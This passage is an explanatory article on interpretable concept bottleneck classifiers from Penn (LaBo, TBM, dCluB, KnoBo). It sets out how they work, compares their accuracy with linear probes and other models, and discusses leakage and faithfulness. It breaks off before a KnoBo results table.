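# LaBo and the Penn concept bottleneck models: interpretable classifiers built with language models

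## What is a concept bottleneck, and what did the Penn group claim?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of human-readable concepts, such as "black wingtips", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. An ordinary neural network instead goes from pixels to answer through a computation that people can't read. Mark Yatskar, Chris Callison-Burch and their students at the University of Pennsylvania build CBMs whose concepts come from a language model rather than a human expert. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) introduced the best known of these systems, LaBo, which classifies images. Later versions classify text (TBM) and medical scans (KnoBo).

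Take a photograph of a white bird on a beach, and a toy model that covers two species and three concepts. With made-up numbers, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Concept | Score in this photo | Weight for white pelican | Weight for arctic tern |
|---|---|---|---|
| huge yellow bill | 0.9 | 2 | −1 |
| black wingtips | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| black cap | 0.1 | −1 | 3 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **2.5** | **−0.2** |

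The model multiplies each concept score by the species' weight for that concept and adds the results. The pelican scores higher, 2.5 to −0.2, and the bill contributes 1.8 of its total.

The model is y = f(g(x)), where x is the image, g turns it into concept scores, and f turns the scores into the label y. Anyone can read f, which in the toy model is six weights. But in practice g is a large neural network, and the model's output doesn't show which pixels raised or lowered the score for "black cap". The model therefore explains only the step from scores to label, and that explanation is only as good as the match between each score and its name.

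### The 2020 models

Researchers built classifiers of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, before the term "concept bottleneck" was in use, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) with a simple method that works with any neural network. They resize one of the network's layers so that it has one neuron per concept, and add a training penalty whenever a neuron's output differs from the human label for its concept.

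They tried the recipe on two tasks. The first was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The second was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. For birds, f was a weighted sum, as in the toy model. For knees, it was a small three-layer network, which is hard to interpret at a glance. So a bottleneck guarantees that the prediction passes through the concepts, but not that the second step is simple. The Penn image models keep f linear.

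Koh and colleagues also compared three ways of training. An "independent" model learns g and f separately, with f trained on the true concept labels. A "sequential" model learns g first and then trains f on the scores that g produces. A "joint" model learns both at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a number the designer picks. A small λ lets training move the concept scores away from the true concept labels when that reduces the label error.

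On birds, the standard network misidentified the species in 17.5% of images, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and about 24% for the independent and sequential models. On knees, the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level scale. This difference between the tasks is expected because radiologists grade knees using the clinical features in the concept list, so the list contains most of what the label depends on.

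In return, users get explanations, interventions and debugging, according to *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of the field by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026). The explanation is the table above. An intervention means correcting a concept score by hand and having the model predict again. If a birdwatcher sees a black cap that the toy model missed and sets that score to 1, the pelican's total falls to 1.6, the tern's rises to 2.5, and the label changes from pelican to tern. Debugging means finding out which half of the model failed. When a classifier calls a living room a bedroom, either g detected a bed that isn't there, or f gave the right concepts the wrong weights.

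Koh and colleagues tested interventions with a simulated expert who always supplied the true concept value. On the knee x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, accuracy didn't rise much until the expert had corrected several groups of attributes. One joint knee model trained with a very small λ got slightly worse when given the true values. Its scores had drifted from the concepts they were named after, so the true values were no longer the inputs f had learned to use.

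Koh and colleagues also tested robustness by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The standard network had an error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint CBM. They warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not bring this benefit. This matters for KnoBo, which aims for the same kind of robustness in medical images.

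The rival approach is post-hoc explanation, which means training an ordinary network and then constructing an account of what it did. CBMs are "interpretable by design" because the explanation is part of the computation. Koh and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to recover the bird attributes from inside the finished standard network. These classifiers got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the CBMs. Even an accurate readout would not let the user change one concept and see how the prediction changes.

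Post-hoc methods may lack faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. For f, a linear CBM is faithful by construction, since the weighted sum is the computation. A single concept is faithful if its score tracks what its name describes, which no architecture guarantees. Yang and colleagues give the example in the LaBo paper of a concept called "usually round" that scores high for both circles and stripes, so its name misdescribes the computation.

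### Two obstacles and a shortcut

Before LaBo, two things kept CBMs out of wide use. Someone had to label the concepts in the training images, which for specialised subjects means paying experts. And accuracy often fell below that of an unrestricted network, as it did on birds. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, went after both. (Despite the name, their models do predict through concepts; "post-hoc" means that they add the bottleneck to a network that somebody has already trained.)

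Yuksekgonul and colleagues had two solutions for the labels. They could learn each concept from a separate dataset, using 50 pairs of images with and without it. Or they could use CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into one vector space, so that the dot product of an image vector and a text vector measures how well the two match. With CLIP, a designer can add the concept "stripes" just by typing the word. The team took its phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that cats have whiskers. LaBo replaces ConceptNet with a language model.

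Accuracy was harder to achieve. CBMs are usually compared with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen features of a pretrained network. The probe uses the same features as the CBM but does not have to go through concepts. It is also the "black box" in the LaBo comparisons. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the linear probe reached 70.1%. The post-hoc CBM reached 52.0% with concepts learned from labelled images and 60.0% with CLIP concepts.

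To close the gap, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a bypass and called the result PCBM-h, for "hybrid". The hybrid computes f(g(x)) + r(z), where z is the image features and r is a second linear classifier that works directly on them. They trained f first, froze it and the concepts, and then fit r to the remaining errors. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 68.0% with the labelled concepts and 69.1% with CLIP's.

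They defend the bypass by pointing out that a user can always drop r and see what the concepts alone would have predicted. They add that, in their analysis, r changed the concept-based prediction only where it was wrong and left confident predictions unchanged. They also concede that r may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Yang and colleagues reject the bypass because, they say, it "effectively ensembles CBM with an end-to-end model, undermining interpretability".

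The Penn objection seems right. Dropping r lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points in the version with labelled concepts, so r must change the label of at least 16 in every 100 test images. The concept scores do not explain the answers for those images, which are the hard cases where a user would most want an explanation. The concept scores, f and r are also all linear, so the hybrid is a single linear classifier on the image features, which is a linear probe. The training objective for r has no penalty to keep the hybrid from becoming one. LaBo is linear in CLIP's features too, but each of its weights belongs to a named concept.

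Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side channel from input to label prevents clean intervention on a concept, because the side channel may carry information about the same concept. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) treats PCBM-h as one member of a family of such models and proposes an interpretability score for all of them: the share of inputs on which the prediction stays the same when the side channel is switched off. Leading models trained only for accuracy scored poorly. Adding a penalty for disagreement between predictions made with and without the side channel improved the scores.

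Their analysis also shows that a model may rely on a bypass even when the concept list has no gaps. Suppose the right label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the label, but no weighted sum of them can compute it, so a linear model with a bypass will rely on the bypass.

Leakage is harder to spot than a bypass, which a designer can see in the architecture and leave out. It occurs when concept scores carry information about the label beyond what the concepts' names mean. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers, so the model may learn to encode that information in the score for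 tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also overwrites the information about spread, which changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

Graded scores, which LaBo uses, make this easier than yes-or-no values do, because a number such as 0.37 can carry extra information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives the example of a model that has to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "4" and "5", on data that contain no 4s or 5s. If graded scores predict the label better than yes-or-no values on such data, the concepts' names cannot be the reason.

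### The Penn group, ASSET and the claim

Yatskar, an assistant professor of computer and information science, came to Penn from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Callison-Burch is a professor in the same department. Their doctoral student Yue Yang is first author of the LaBo and KnoBo papers, and another student, Josh Ludan, is first author of the text version. Yatskar explains in his *Research Statement* that the motive for the work is that people can audit and debug systems that represent what they do in language. He describes the difficulty as showing that such systems can be as accurate as ordinary deep networks.

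In the LaBo paper, Yang and colleagues claim to have built the first CBMs that come close to black-box accuracy without hand-specified concepts. Yatskar made the broader case in a seminar at Penn's ASSET Center on 29 November 2023. In the abstract of that talk, *Inherent Interpretability via Language Model Guided Bottleneck Design* (Yatskar, 2023), he argues that post-hoc explanations aren't guaranteed to be faithful, and that people wrongly assume inherently interpretable models are too simple to perform well. He says his own models "perform competitively to their uninterpretable counterparts" in image classification, text classification and visual question answering, and sometimes beat them when training data are scarce.

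That is a claim about accuracy, which test scores can settle. The abstract also implies that a bottleneck provides faithfulness, which post-hoc methods cannot guarantee. This is true of the weighted sum, but whether it is true of the concepts themselves depends on g, which in LaBo is CLIP.

ASSET stands for "AI-enabled Systems: Safety, Explainability and Trustworthiness". Penn's engineering school set up the ASSET Center in the summer of 2022 under the computer scientist Rajeev Alur. According to its *About ASSET* page, the center aims to develop tools that let designers guarantee that AI systems work reliably and let users trust them, and it first applied its work to medicine.

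The ASSET Center has a limited connection to the bottleneck work. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge gifts from ASSET and Ai2 in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, the KnoBo paper. The LaBo paper does not mention the center; its acknowledgements list the US defence and intelligence research agencies DARPA and IARPA, the National Science Foundation and Ai2. ASSET has also passed on money from Amazon Web Services to the students. In *Amazon Provides Gift to 10 Penn Engineering PhD students*, Fischler (2023) lists LaBo's second author, Artemis Panagopoulou, among the recipients, for work on image classifiers with language-model concepts. ASSET named Yang to its 2025 group of Amazon-funded students, and its 2026 list includes Ludan.

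Research on CBMs has grown quickly. Knab and colleagues, whose survey appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2026, reviewed more than 100 works on CBMs, including two from 2020, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images, so Penn's text version is somewhat unusual. As in LaBo, researchers increasingly take concepts from a language model or a vision-language model and score them with CLIP or a similar model. Knab and colleagues note that this may only replace the need for labelled concepts with the need for a pretrained model that matches words to images correctly. They found no standard protocol for checking whether a model does this.

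## How does LaBo work, and how accurate is it?

LaBo turns a list of class names and some labelled images into a classifier. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, writes the concepts, and CLIP scores them. Neither model gets any further training. LaBo uses the labelled images to help choose which concepts to keep and to train the linear layer that turns concept scores into a label.

### Writing the concepts

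Yang and colleagues give GPT-3 five prompts per class, asking what the class looks like and for its appearance, colour, pattern and shape. In specialised datasets they add the general category to the class name, because GPT-3 otherwise described "bishop of Llandaff", a flower, as a bishop. GPT-3 still described the computer device instead of the animal for the class "mouse" in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Generating 500 sentences for each class took about five minutes and cost about $0.20.

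A sentence often contains more than one concept. For example, "The hen is brown and has a white chest" contains "brown" and "white chest". T5, a smaller language model, splits such sentences into separate concepts. The team trained it on 500 sentences that they had split by hand.

LaBo then removes class names from the concepts. If "white pelican" could serve as a concept, CLIP would match the name to the photo directly, and the explanation would be circular, since it would identify the bird as a pelican because it looks like a pelican. A text search replaces each class name with the general category, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower". It also deletes phrases that contain all the words of a class name in another order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for "carrot cake".

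### Choosing which concepts to keep

By default LaBo keeps 50 concepts per class, which makes 50,000 for ImageNet. To choose them, Yang and colleagues give every possible set C of concepts for a class a score:

F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max cos(s, c)

The first sum runs over the chosen concepts c and rewards discriminability, meaning that a concept fits a few classes much better than the rest. The second sum measures coverage. It runs over all the candidates s for that class, chosen or not, and adds up each one's cosine similarity, in CLIP's text space, to the nearest chosen concept. Coverage is high when each candidate GPT-3 wrote has a similar concept in the chosen set. The weights α and β set the balance between the two sums.

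To get D(c), LaBo averages the dot product between the concept and the training images of each class, then divides by the total over all classes. This gives each class a share p, and D(c) = Σ p ln p, the negative of the entropy. In an invented example with three classes, the concept "black cap" has shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so its D is about −0.95. The concept "has feathers" has three equal shares, so its D is about −1.10. A higher D is better, so LaBo would favor "black cap".

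D(c) measures how concentrated the shares are, but not which class they concentrate on. If GPT-3 wrote a sentence about pelicans and CLIP matched it mostly to terns, the sentence would still get a high D. The formula therefore relies on GPT-3 having written something true of the right class.

There are about 10^69 ways to choose 50 concepts from 500 candidates, too many to score them all. LaBo instead chooses greedily, repeatedly adding the concept that raises F most until it has 50. This works because F is submodular, meaning a concept adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. For example, "cap of black feathers" adds little coverage to a set that already includes "black cap". For a submodular function that never falls as the set grows, a classic theorem guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible score.

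Yang and colleagues state that F meets the second condition, but as written it doesn't, because D(c) is never above zero, so adding a concept can lower the total. Adding ln N to every D(c), where N is the number of classes, fixes this by making them all zero or more. Every set of 50 gains the same amount, so the greedy choices stay the same, and the guarantee holds for the shifted score as long as the cosines aren't negative.

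On ImageNet, the best settings had β = 0, which removes the coverage term from F and leaves a plain sum. Greedy selection then takes the 50 concepts with the highest D.

### Scoring and weighting

LaBo scores each concept by taking the dot product of CLIP's embeddings of the image and the concept. A linear layer then combines these scores, using a learned weight for each pair of class and concept. Before training, each weight is 1 if GPT-3 wrote the concept for that class and 0 otherwise, so LaBo picks the class whose concepts have the highest total score.

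Before using the weights, LaBo passes them through a softmax, a function that makes numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1. Yang and colleagues write that the softmax runs along the concepts, which would make each class's weights add up to 1 across all the concepts. Their formula instead sums over classes, which would make each concept's weights add up to 1 across the classes. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of layer and applies the softmax along the concepts, so the wording is more likely to be right than the formula.

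Either way, no weight can be negative. In the toy model of the previous section, a black cap counted against the pelican with a weight of −1, but in LaBo it can only count for the tern. No weight can be exactly zero either, so a prediction on CIFAR-100 is a sum of 5,000 terms, and a table of the top three concepts shows only a small part of it.

Removing the softmax lowers mean accuracy from 63.0% to 52.7% with one training image per class, and from 85.7% to 81.3% with all the data. Unconstrained weights can take any values that softmax weights can, so the constraint must make good weights easier to find during training.

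### Accuracy against the linear probe

Yang and colleagues tested LaBo on 11 datasets of everyday objects, food, aircraft, flowers, birds, human actions, textures, skin tumours and satellite images. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. A "shot" is one labelled training image per class.

| Training data | LaBo | Linear probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 shot | 63.35 | 51.69 | +11.66 |
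| 2 shots | 68.10 | 65.13 | +2.97 |
| 4 shots | 72.08 | 72.33 | −0.25 |
| 8 shots | 76.19 | 77.38 | −1.19 |
| 16 shots | 79.11 | 81.53 | −2.42 |
| All data | 85.72 | 87.38 | −1.66 |
| **Average** | 74.09 | 72.57 | +1.52 |

LaBo's average lead of 1.5 points comes entirely from the 1-shot and 2-shot settings. It trails in the other four, and without the 1-shot result it would trail by 0.5 points on average.

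Results on individual datasets follow the same pattern. At 1 shot, LaBo wins on 10 of the 11, with its largest lead on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100 (91.1% to 62.4%). The exception is the flower dataset, where much of what GPT-3 wrote was not visual, such as scientific names. With all the data, LaBo loses on 10 of the 11 and wins only on ImageNet, by 0.07 points.

The LaBo abstract's claim of "similar accuracy to black box models" holds on average. The mean gap of 1.7 points between LaBo and the probe is small, though it amounts to 13% more errors for LaBo. The gap is larger on some datasets. LaBo gets 8.8% of satellite images wrong and the probe 5.0%, and on textures the error rates are 22.7% and 18.3%.

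The few-shot figures for both methods depend on settings that Yang and colleagues tuned on separate development sets. For the birds, these sets contain ten labelled images per class, so a user with only one labelled image per class could not tune the settings this way.

Other groups have since reported very similar numbers. On ten of the datasets, He and colleagues trained LaBo and the probe three times each. LaBo scored 63.0% and the probe 51.8% at 1 shot; with all the data, LaBo scored 85.2% and the probe 86.9%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a smaller version of CLIP and all 11 datasets. LaBo scored lower than the probe on every dataset, by 1.2 points on average.

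LaBo's one large failure in these later papers is on SKIN-40, a skin-disease dataset that Yang and colleagues didn't use. In *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) report 50.0% for LaBo and 79.3% for the linear probe on this dataset.

### Accuracy against other bottleneck models

Yang and colleagues compare LaBo on CIFAR-100 with the post-hoc CBM (PCBM) and with PCBM-h, a hybrid that bypasses its concepts. PCBM reaches 56.0% accuracy, LaBo 69.1%, PCBM-h 69.9% and the linear probe 70.1%. LaBo therefore nearly matches the hybrid without a bypass. Its 13-point lead over PCBM is somewhat overstated, because Yang and colleagues cite an early workshop version of the PCBM paper. The later version reports 60.0%, which reduces the lead to nine points.

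The paper also compares LaBo with CompDL on CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used. CompDL is a linear layer over CLIP scores for human-written descriptions. Trained on all the data, CompDL reaches 52.6%, LaBo 71.8% and the probe 75.5%. With one training image per class, CompDL reaches 13.6%, LaBo 35.1% and the probe 28.4%. These runs used a small CLIP model to match CompDL's. With the larger model from the main experiments, LaBo reaches 81.9% on CUB and the probe 84.5%.

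### Where the accuracy comes from

Yang and colleagues also changed one part of LaBo at a time. They compared five ways of choosing 50 concepts per class from GPT-3's output, and averaged the accuracy over the 11 datasets. (The full method's 1-shot figure here is slightly below the one in the main results.)

| How the concepts are chosen | 1 shot | All data |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the class's images | 54.59 | 84.88 |
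| At random | 59.24 | 85.06 |
| Coverage only | 59.73 | 85.60 |
| Discriminability only | 60.99 | 85.31 |
| Both (LaBo) | 63.03 | 85.71 |

LaBo's selection function improves accuracy over choosing concepts at random by 3.8 points with one training image per class and by 0.65 points with all the training data. Choosing the concepts that best match a class's images does worse than choosing at random, probably because it selects near-duplicates and phrases that fit every class.

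The number of concepts matters more. With one concept per class instead of 50, accuracy falls to 41.9% at 1 shot and 79.0% with all the data. But with ten per class and plenty of data, accuracy is 84.7%, so a user who wants a shorter list to read loses about one point of accuracy.

Yang et al. also tried replacing the language model on ImageNet. At 1 shot, accuracy was 51.1% with the largest GPT-3 model and 43.1% with the smallest. With all the data, the four sizes they tried scored between 83.8% and 84.0%. Definitions from the dictionary database WordNet scored 49.4% at 1 shot, beat GPT-3's concepts from 2 to 16 shots, and reached 83.9% with all the data. He et al. used no language model and built concepts from common English words, such as "white bear". Averaged over their ten datasets, accuracy was five points lower than LaBo's at 1 shot and 0.4 points higher with all the data.

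So the quality of the text matters mainly when images are scarce. Accuracy with all the data is a poor test of the concepts, because good and mediocre ones lead to nearly the same accuracy.

### Is the linear probe a fair "black box"?

The probe learns from images alone. It receives the label "white pelican" only as a class number, and at 1 shot it has a single photo of the class. LaBo has the photo plus 500 sentences from GPT-3. Its lead with few training images could therefore come from the extra information about the classes, which is unrelated to interpretability.

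When there is little training data, a fairer comparison is with CLIP itself, used "zero-shot". It compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a white pelican" and picks the best match, so it needs no training images. Anyone who has one labelled photo per class also has the class names, and so can always use this method. The LaBo paper and its supplement don't include it, but *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot results for the same CLIP model that LaBo uses. The table compares them with Yang and colleagues' figures.

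| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Probe, 1 shot | LaBo, 1 shot | LaBo, 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 91.0 | 57.8 | 80.4 | 88.8 |
| ImageNet | 71.4 | 42.3 | 51.1 | 72.6 |
| Birds | 63.4 | 47.7 | 54.2 | 80.7 |
| Textures | 53.2 | 41.7 | 53.6 | 70.2 |
| Aircraft | 32.6 | 28.3 | 32.7 | 55.0 |
| Flowers | 79.3 | 88.1 | 82.1 | 98.7 |

With no training, CLIP clearly beats 1-shot LaBo on food, ImageNet and birds, and roughly ties with it on textures and aircraft. On food it also beats 16-shot LaBo. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues report zero-shot accuracies of 86.0% and 55.6%, below 1-shot LaBo, while Zhong and colleagues list 95.2% and 77.2% for plain CLIP, well above it. Differences in how the phrases were worded might explain the gap.

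LaBo is at a disadvantage here because it isn't allowed to use class names, but that restriction makes its explanations worth reading. Zhang and colleagues also classified images by their average match to LaBo's concepts, without any training, which is close to LaBo's starting point. Accuracy was 52.2% on food, 37.8% on ImageNet and 16.2% on birds. GPT-3's descriptions evidently give CLIP much less information than the class names do. LaBo's few-shot results are good for a model that has to work without names, but they don't show that it beats the best black-box model available to a user.

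The LaBo supplement compares LaBo with CoOp, a method that keeps the class name and learns the context around it. On five datasets at 16 shots, LaBo and CoOp both average 70.1%, and the linear probe averages 72.2%. LaBo's lead over the probe is at 1 or 2 shots, where a method that uses the class names would have been a harder test.

When data is plentiful, a linear probe on frozen CLIP features may be too weak a black box for a fair comparison. Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune CLIP, that is, adjust the network itself to each dataset. Zhong and colleagues did, using LoRA, which needs relatively little compute because it trains only small add-on matrices. Their fine-tuned model averaged 87.1% with all the data, against 86.8% for the linear probe, so on this evidence the probe is a reasonable stand-in for a fine-tuned model.

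Zhong and colleagues' own CBM scored higher, averaging 90.0%. It learns which parts of an image to use for each concept. Their black boxes did not have that component, and a black box that did might well score higher too.

The probe also has a small advantage because it uses CLIP's image features before CLIP projects them into the space that images share with text, while LaBo uses them after. Some of the 1.7-point gap may come from that projection rather than from the concepts.

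LaBo and the probe are both linear in CLIP's features, which is another reason to expect them to have similar accuracy. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that this can make the concepts redundant. With enough concepts and unconstrained weights, the model can match a linear probe whatever the concepts are, even if they are random strings of letters.

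Their examples are other CBMs, and LaBo's softmax does restrict its weights somewhat. If the softmax is taken over the concepts, LaBo describes each class by a weighted average of concept vectors, while a probe can use any vector. But on nine of the 11 datasets LaBo has more concepts than the 768 numbers in CLIP's image vector, which leaves a lot of room to fit the labels. LaBo comes within two points of the probe, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to use it but is weak evidence that the model recognises pelicans by their bills.

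## Does the method work for text and medical images?

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced the Text Bottleneck Model (TBM) in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. GPT-4 proposes the concepts and scores them, and a linear layer turns the scores into a label. TBM has at most 30 concepts, and their scores are usually +1, 0 or −1, so it has far less room than LaBo to fit the labels with scores that don't match the concepts' names.

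### How TBM finds its concepts

A TBM concept is a question with a fixed set of answers. For product reviews, the question for "build quality" is what the review says about how well the product is made. The answers are positive (+1), negative (−1), uncertain (0) and not applicable (0), and a written guide explains when to use each one.

TBM starts with an empty list of concepts and runs for 30 rounds. Each round begins with training texts that get similar concept scores but that the current model labels badly. Suppose the list contains only "atmosphere" and "food quality". A three-star restaurant review praises both but complains about the limited menu, while a five-star review praises both and the choice of dishes. Both score +1 on each concept, so the linear layer has to give them the same rating.

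GPT-4 receives these reviews, a description of the task and the existing concepts. It then proposes a new concept for telling the reviews apart, in this case "menu variety". A second prompt fixes faults such as an ambiguous question. TBM then retrains the linear layer with the new concept and keeps the concept only if performance on 100 randomly chosen training texts improves by more than a set threshold.

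To score a new review, GPT-4 answers each concept's question and quotes the passage that supports its answer. In one review, the phrase "food for everyone, with 4 generations to feed" led to the answer "wide variety", which counts as +1.

LaBo describes each class, which works for pelicans but would work poorly for a class like "three stars". TBM avoids this problem by starting from the examples it misclassifies.

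### How accurate is TBM?

Ludan and colleagues tested TBM on 12 datasets, usually with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. Six involve sentiment in a broad sense, including film reviews, poems and hate speech. The other six cover news topics, patents, scientific citations, fake news, political partisanship and logical inference. DeBERTa, in the last column, is a smaller language model that predates GPT-4.

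| Datasets | TBM | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | GPT-4, up to 10 examples | DeBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classes (3), accuracy | 89.6% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Sentiment ratings (3), mean squared error | 0.671 | 0.593 | 0.783 | 0.866 |
| Other tasks (6), accuracy | 74.5% | 82.3% | 76.5% | 71.8% |

TBM nearly matches fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on sentiment classes but does somewhat worse on ratings. Ludan and colleagues give its average gap to the best model on ratings as 8.7%, but this is an absolute difference of 0.087 in squared error. TBM's error is 9% to 35% higher than the best model's, depending on the dataset.

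GPT-4 is the most informative comparison because TBM also uses it to read the texts. TBM's lead over GPT-4 on sentiment classification comes entirely from the poems, where TBM scores 80.0% and GPT-4 62.8%. On film and product reviews, TBM averages 94.4% and GPT-4 94.6%. So restricting GPT-4's reading of reviews to a short list of concepts barely reduces accuracy, although TBM learned from 250 labelled examples and GPT-4 had at most ten.

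TBM's two largest shortfalls outside sentiment seem to have different causes. On patents it scores 46.4%, against 60.4% for fine-tuned GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 alone scores only 47.4%, so the bottleneck is probably not the main problem. The bottleneck probably does hurt on fake news, where TBM scores 75.5%, against 84.2% for GPT-4 and 95.0% for fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suggest that fake news doesn't break down into concepts that add up, since whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it.

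TBM and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 both score 86.4% on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. But some of TBM's concepts, such as "hypothesis truthfulness", concern only one of the two sentences. Researchers already knew that one sentence alone is often enough to predict the answer in this dataset. TBM had learned the same shortcut, and its concept list made that easy to see.

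### Are TBM's concepts any good?

Three of the paper's authors checked the concepts for six datasets. They judged 25% redundant, 15% leaky, 9% harder to measure than the label itself, 6% subjective and 1% irrelevant. "Leaky" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this field. A leaky concept performs the labelling task directly, like a hypothetical "overall opinion" concept in a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Even if the score matches the concept's name perfectly, the explanation is circular.

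TBM's acceptance test probably favors such concepts, because a concept that restates the label improves accuracy more than most others. On Yelp reviews, the error fell sharply when TBM added "customer recommendation", which is very close to the star rating it predicts. Unlike LaBo, TBM has no filter for such concepts, and Ludan and colleagues leave one to future work.

They also checked whether the scores match the concepts' names by asking crowd workers to answer the same questions as GPT-4 on two datasets. On restaurant reviews, the median correlation between human and GPT-4 scores was 0.814, and for the median concept, humans and GPT-4 gave the same answer 89% of the time. On fake news, those figures were 0.317 and 55%. Part of the problem was concepts like "fact checking", where GPT-4 had to judge whether a text's claims could be checked but had no outside source to consult. Readers can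 therefore mostly trust the concept scores in the restaurant model, but not in the fake-news model.

TBM is also expensive to run, because GPT-4 must answer one question per concept for every new text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) criticises TBM for this and presents an alternative that handles datasets of more than 500,000 texts without using GPT-4 to label concepts. *ClinStructor* (2025), which extracts features from clinical notes, similarly criticises TBM's repeated rounds. Ludan and colleagues propose training a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's scoring.

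### Visual question answering

*Dynamic Clue Bottlenecks* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, including Yatskar, 2023) describes dCluB, the visual question answering system from Yatskar's 2023 seminar. For each question, a vision-language model called BLIP-2 writes a few sentences of visual evidence, or clues, which take the place of a fixed list of concepts. A large language model, Llama 2, then receives the clues but not the image, and rates each candidate answer from 1 to 9.

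Fu and colleagues compared dCluB with a version of BLIP-2 that they trained to answer directly. On their own set of 291 questions that require reasoning, dCluB scored 74.8% and BLIP-2 scored 71.5%. On samples of 300 questions from two standard benchmarks, dCluB scored slightly lower than BLIP-2, with 57.8% against 58.1% on one and 40.0% against 42.0% on the other.

These scores are competitive, but dCluB is much less of a bottleneck than LaBo or TBM. The black-box BLIP-2 supplies the candidate answers, and dCluB only chooses among them. It makes that choice with a 70-billion-parameter language model, whereas LaBo uses a weighted sum that anyone can check. BLIP-2 was used without such a model, which makes the accuracy comparison less even. Fu and colleagues did not evaluate the quality of the clues in depth, but they found that the clues sometimes include the answer itself.

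### How KnoBo brings in medical knowledge

In medical imaging, the main argument for a bottleneck is robustness. Scheffler (2024), in *Training Medical AI with Knowledge, Not Shortcuts*, recounts how Stanford researchers found in 2018 that their skin-lesion classifier was flagging images with rulers, because most of the photographs of malignant lesions included one. KnoBo, short for "Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks", tries to prevent such shortcuts by making the model base its predictions on the answers to questions a doctor might ask. It differs from LaBo in three ways.

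First, KnoBo takes its concepts from medical documents. Yang and colleagues split 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, into 157 million passages. A keyword search on the name of a disease retrieves ten documents, and GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions such as "Is there lung opacity?", each with a reference to its source. Those questions then become the next search queries. KnoBo drops questions that duplicate others or can't be answered from an image, leaving 150 for X-rays and 150 for skin lesions.

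Second, each concept has its own trained classifier instead of a CLIP dot product. For X-rays, a language model reads 2,000 radiology reports per concept and labels each one by whether it implies that the concept is present. A logistic regression is then trained on these labels to predict the concept's probability from the image features. No comparable reports exist for skin lesions, so the team used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, to write them.

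Third, a penalty pulls the weights of the linear layer towards the signs that medical knowledge would suggest. For each pair of disease and concept, a language model picks an expected sign s, either +1 or −1. Training then minimises

L = classification error + average of |tanh(w) − s|

where w is the weight and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. If s is +1, a weight of 0.5 contributes about 0.54 to the average and a weight of −0.5 about 1.46. The data can still overrule the expected sign, but only if the gain in classification error is worth the penalty. There is no neutral option, so even a concept that has nothing to do with a disease gets a push in one direction.

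### Reversing the shortcut

To test robustness, Yang and colleagues built ten datasets with a deliberate confound, a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in training but has no medical bearing on it. For example, all the training X-rays of one lung condition might come from men and all the X-rays of another from women. The test set reverses this link. The training images don't indicate whether the model should learn the disease or the patient's sex, so anything that favours the disease has to come from outside those images.

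The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. "In" is the in-distribution test, where the confound still holds, and "out" is the out-of-distribution test, where it is reversed. "Ordinary" is the mean over ten other datasets without a deliberate confound. The ViT is a vision transformer (a type of image network) that the team fine-tuned on each dataset. All the models start from networks trained on the same medical images.

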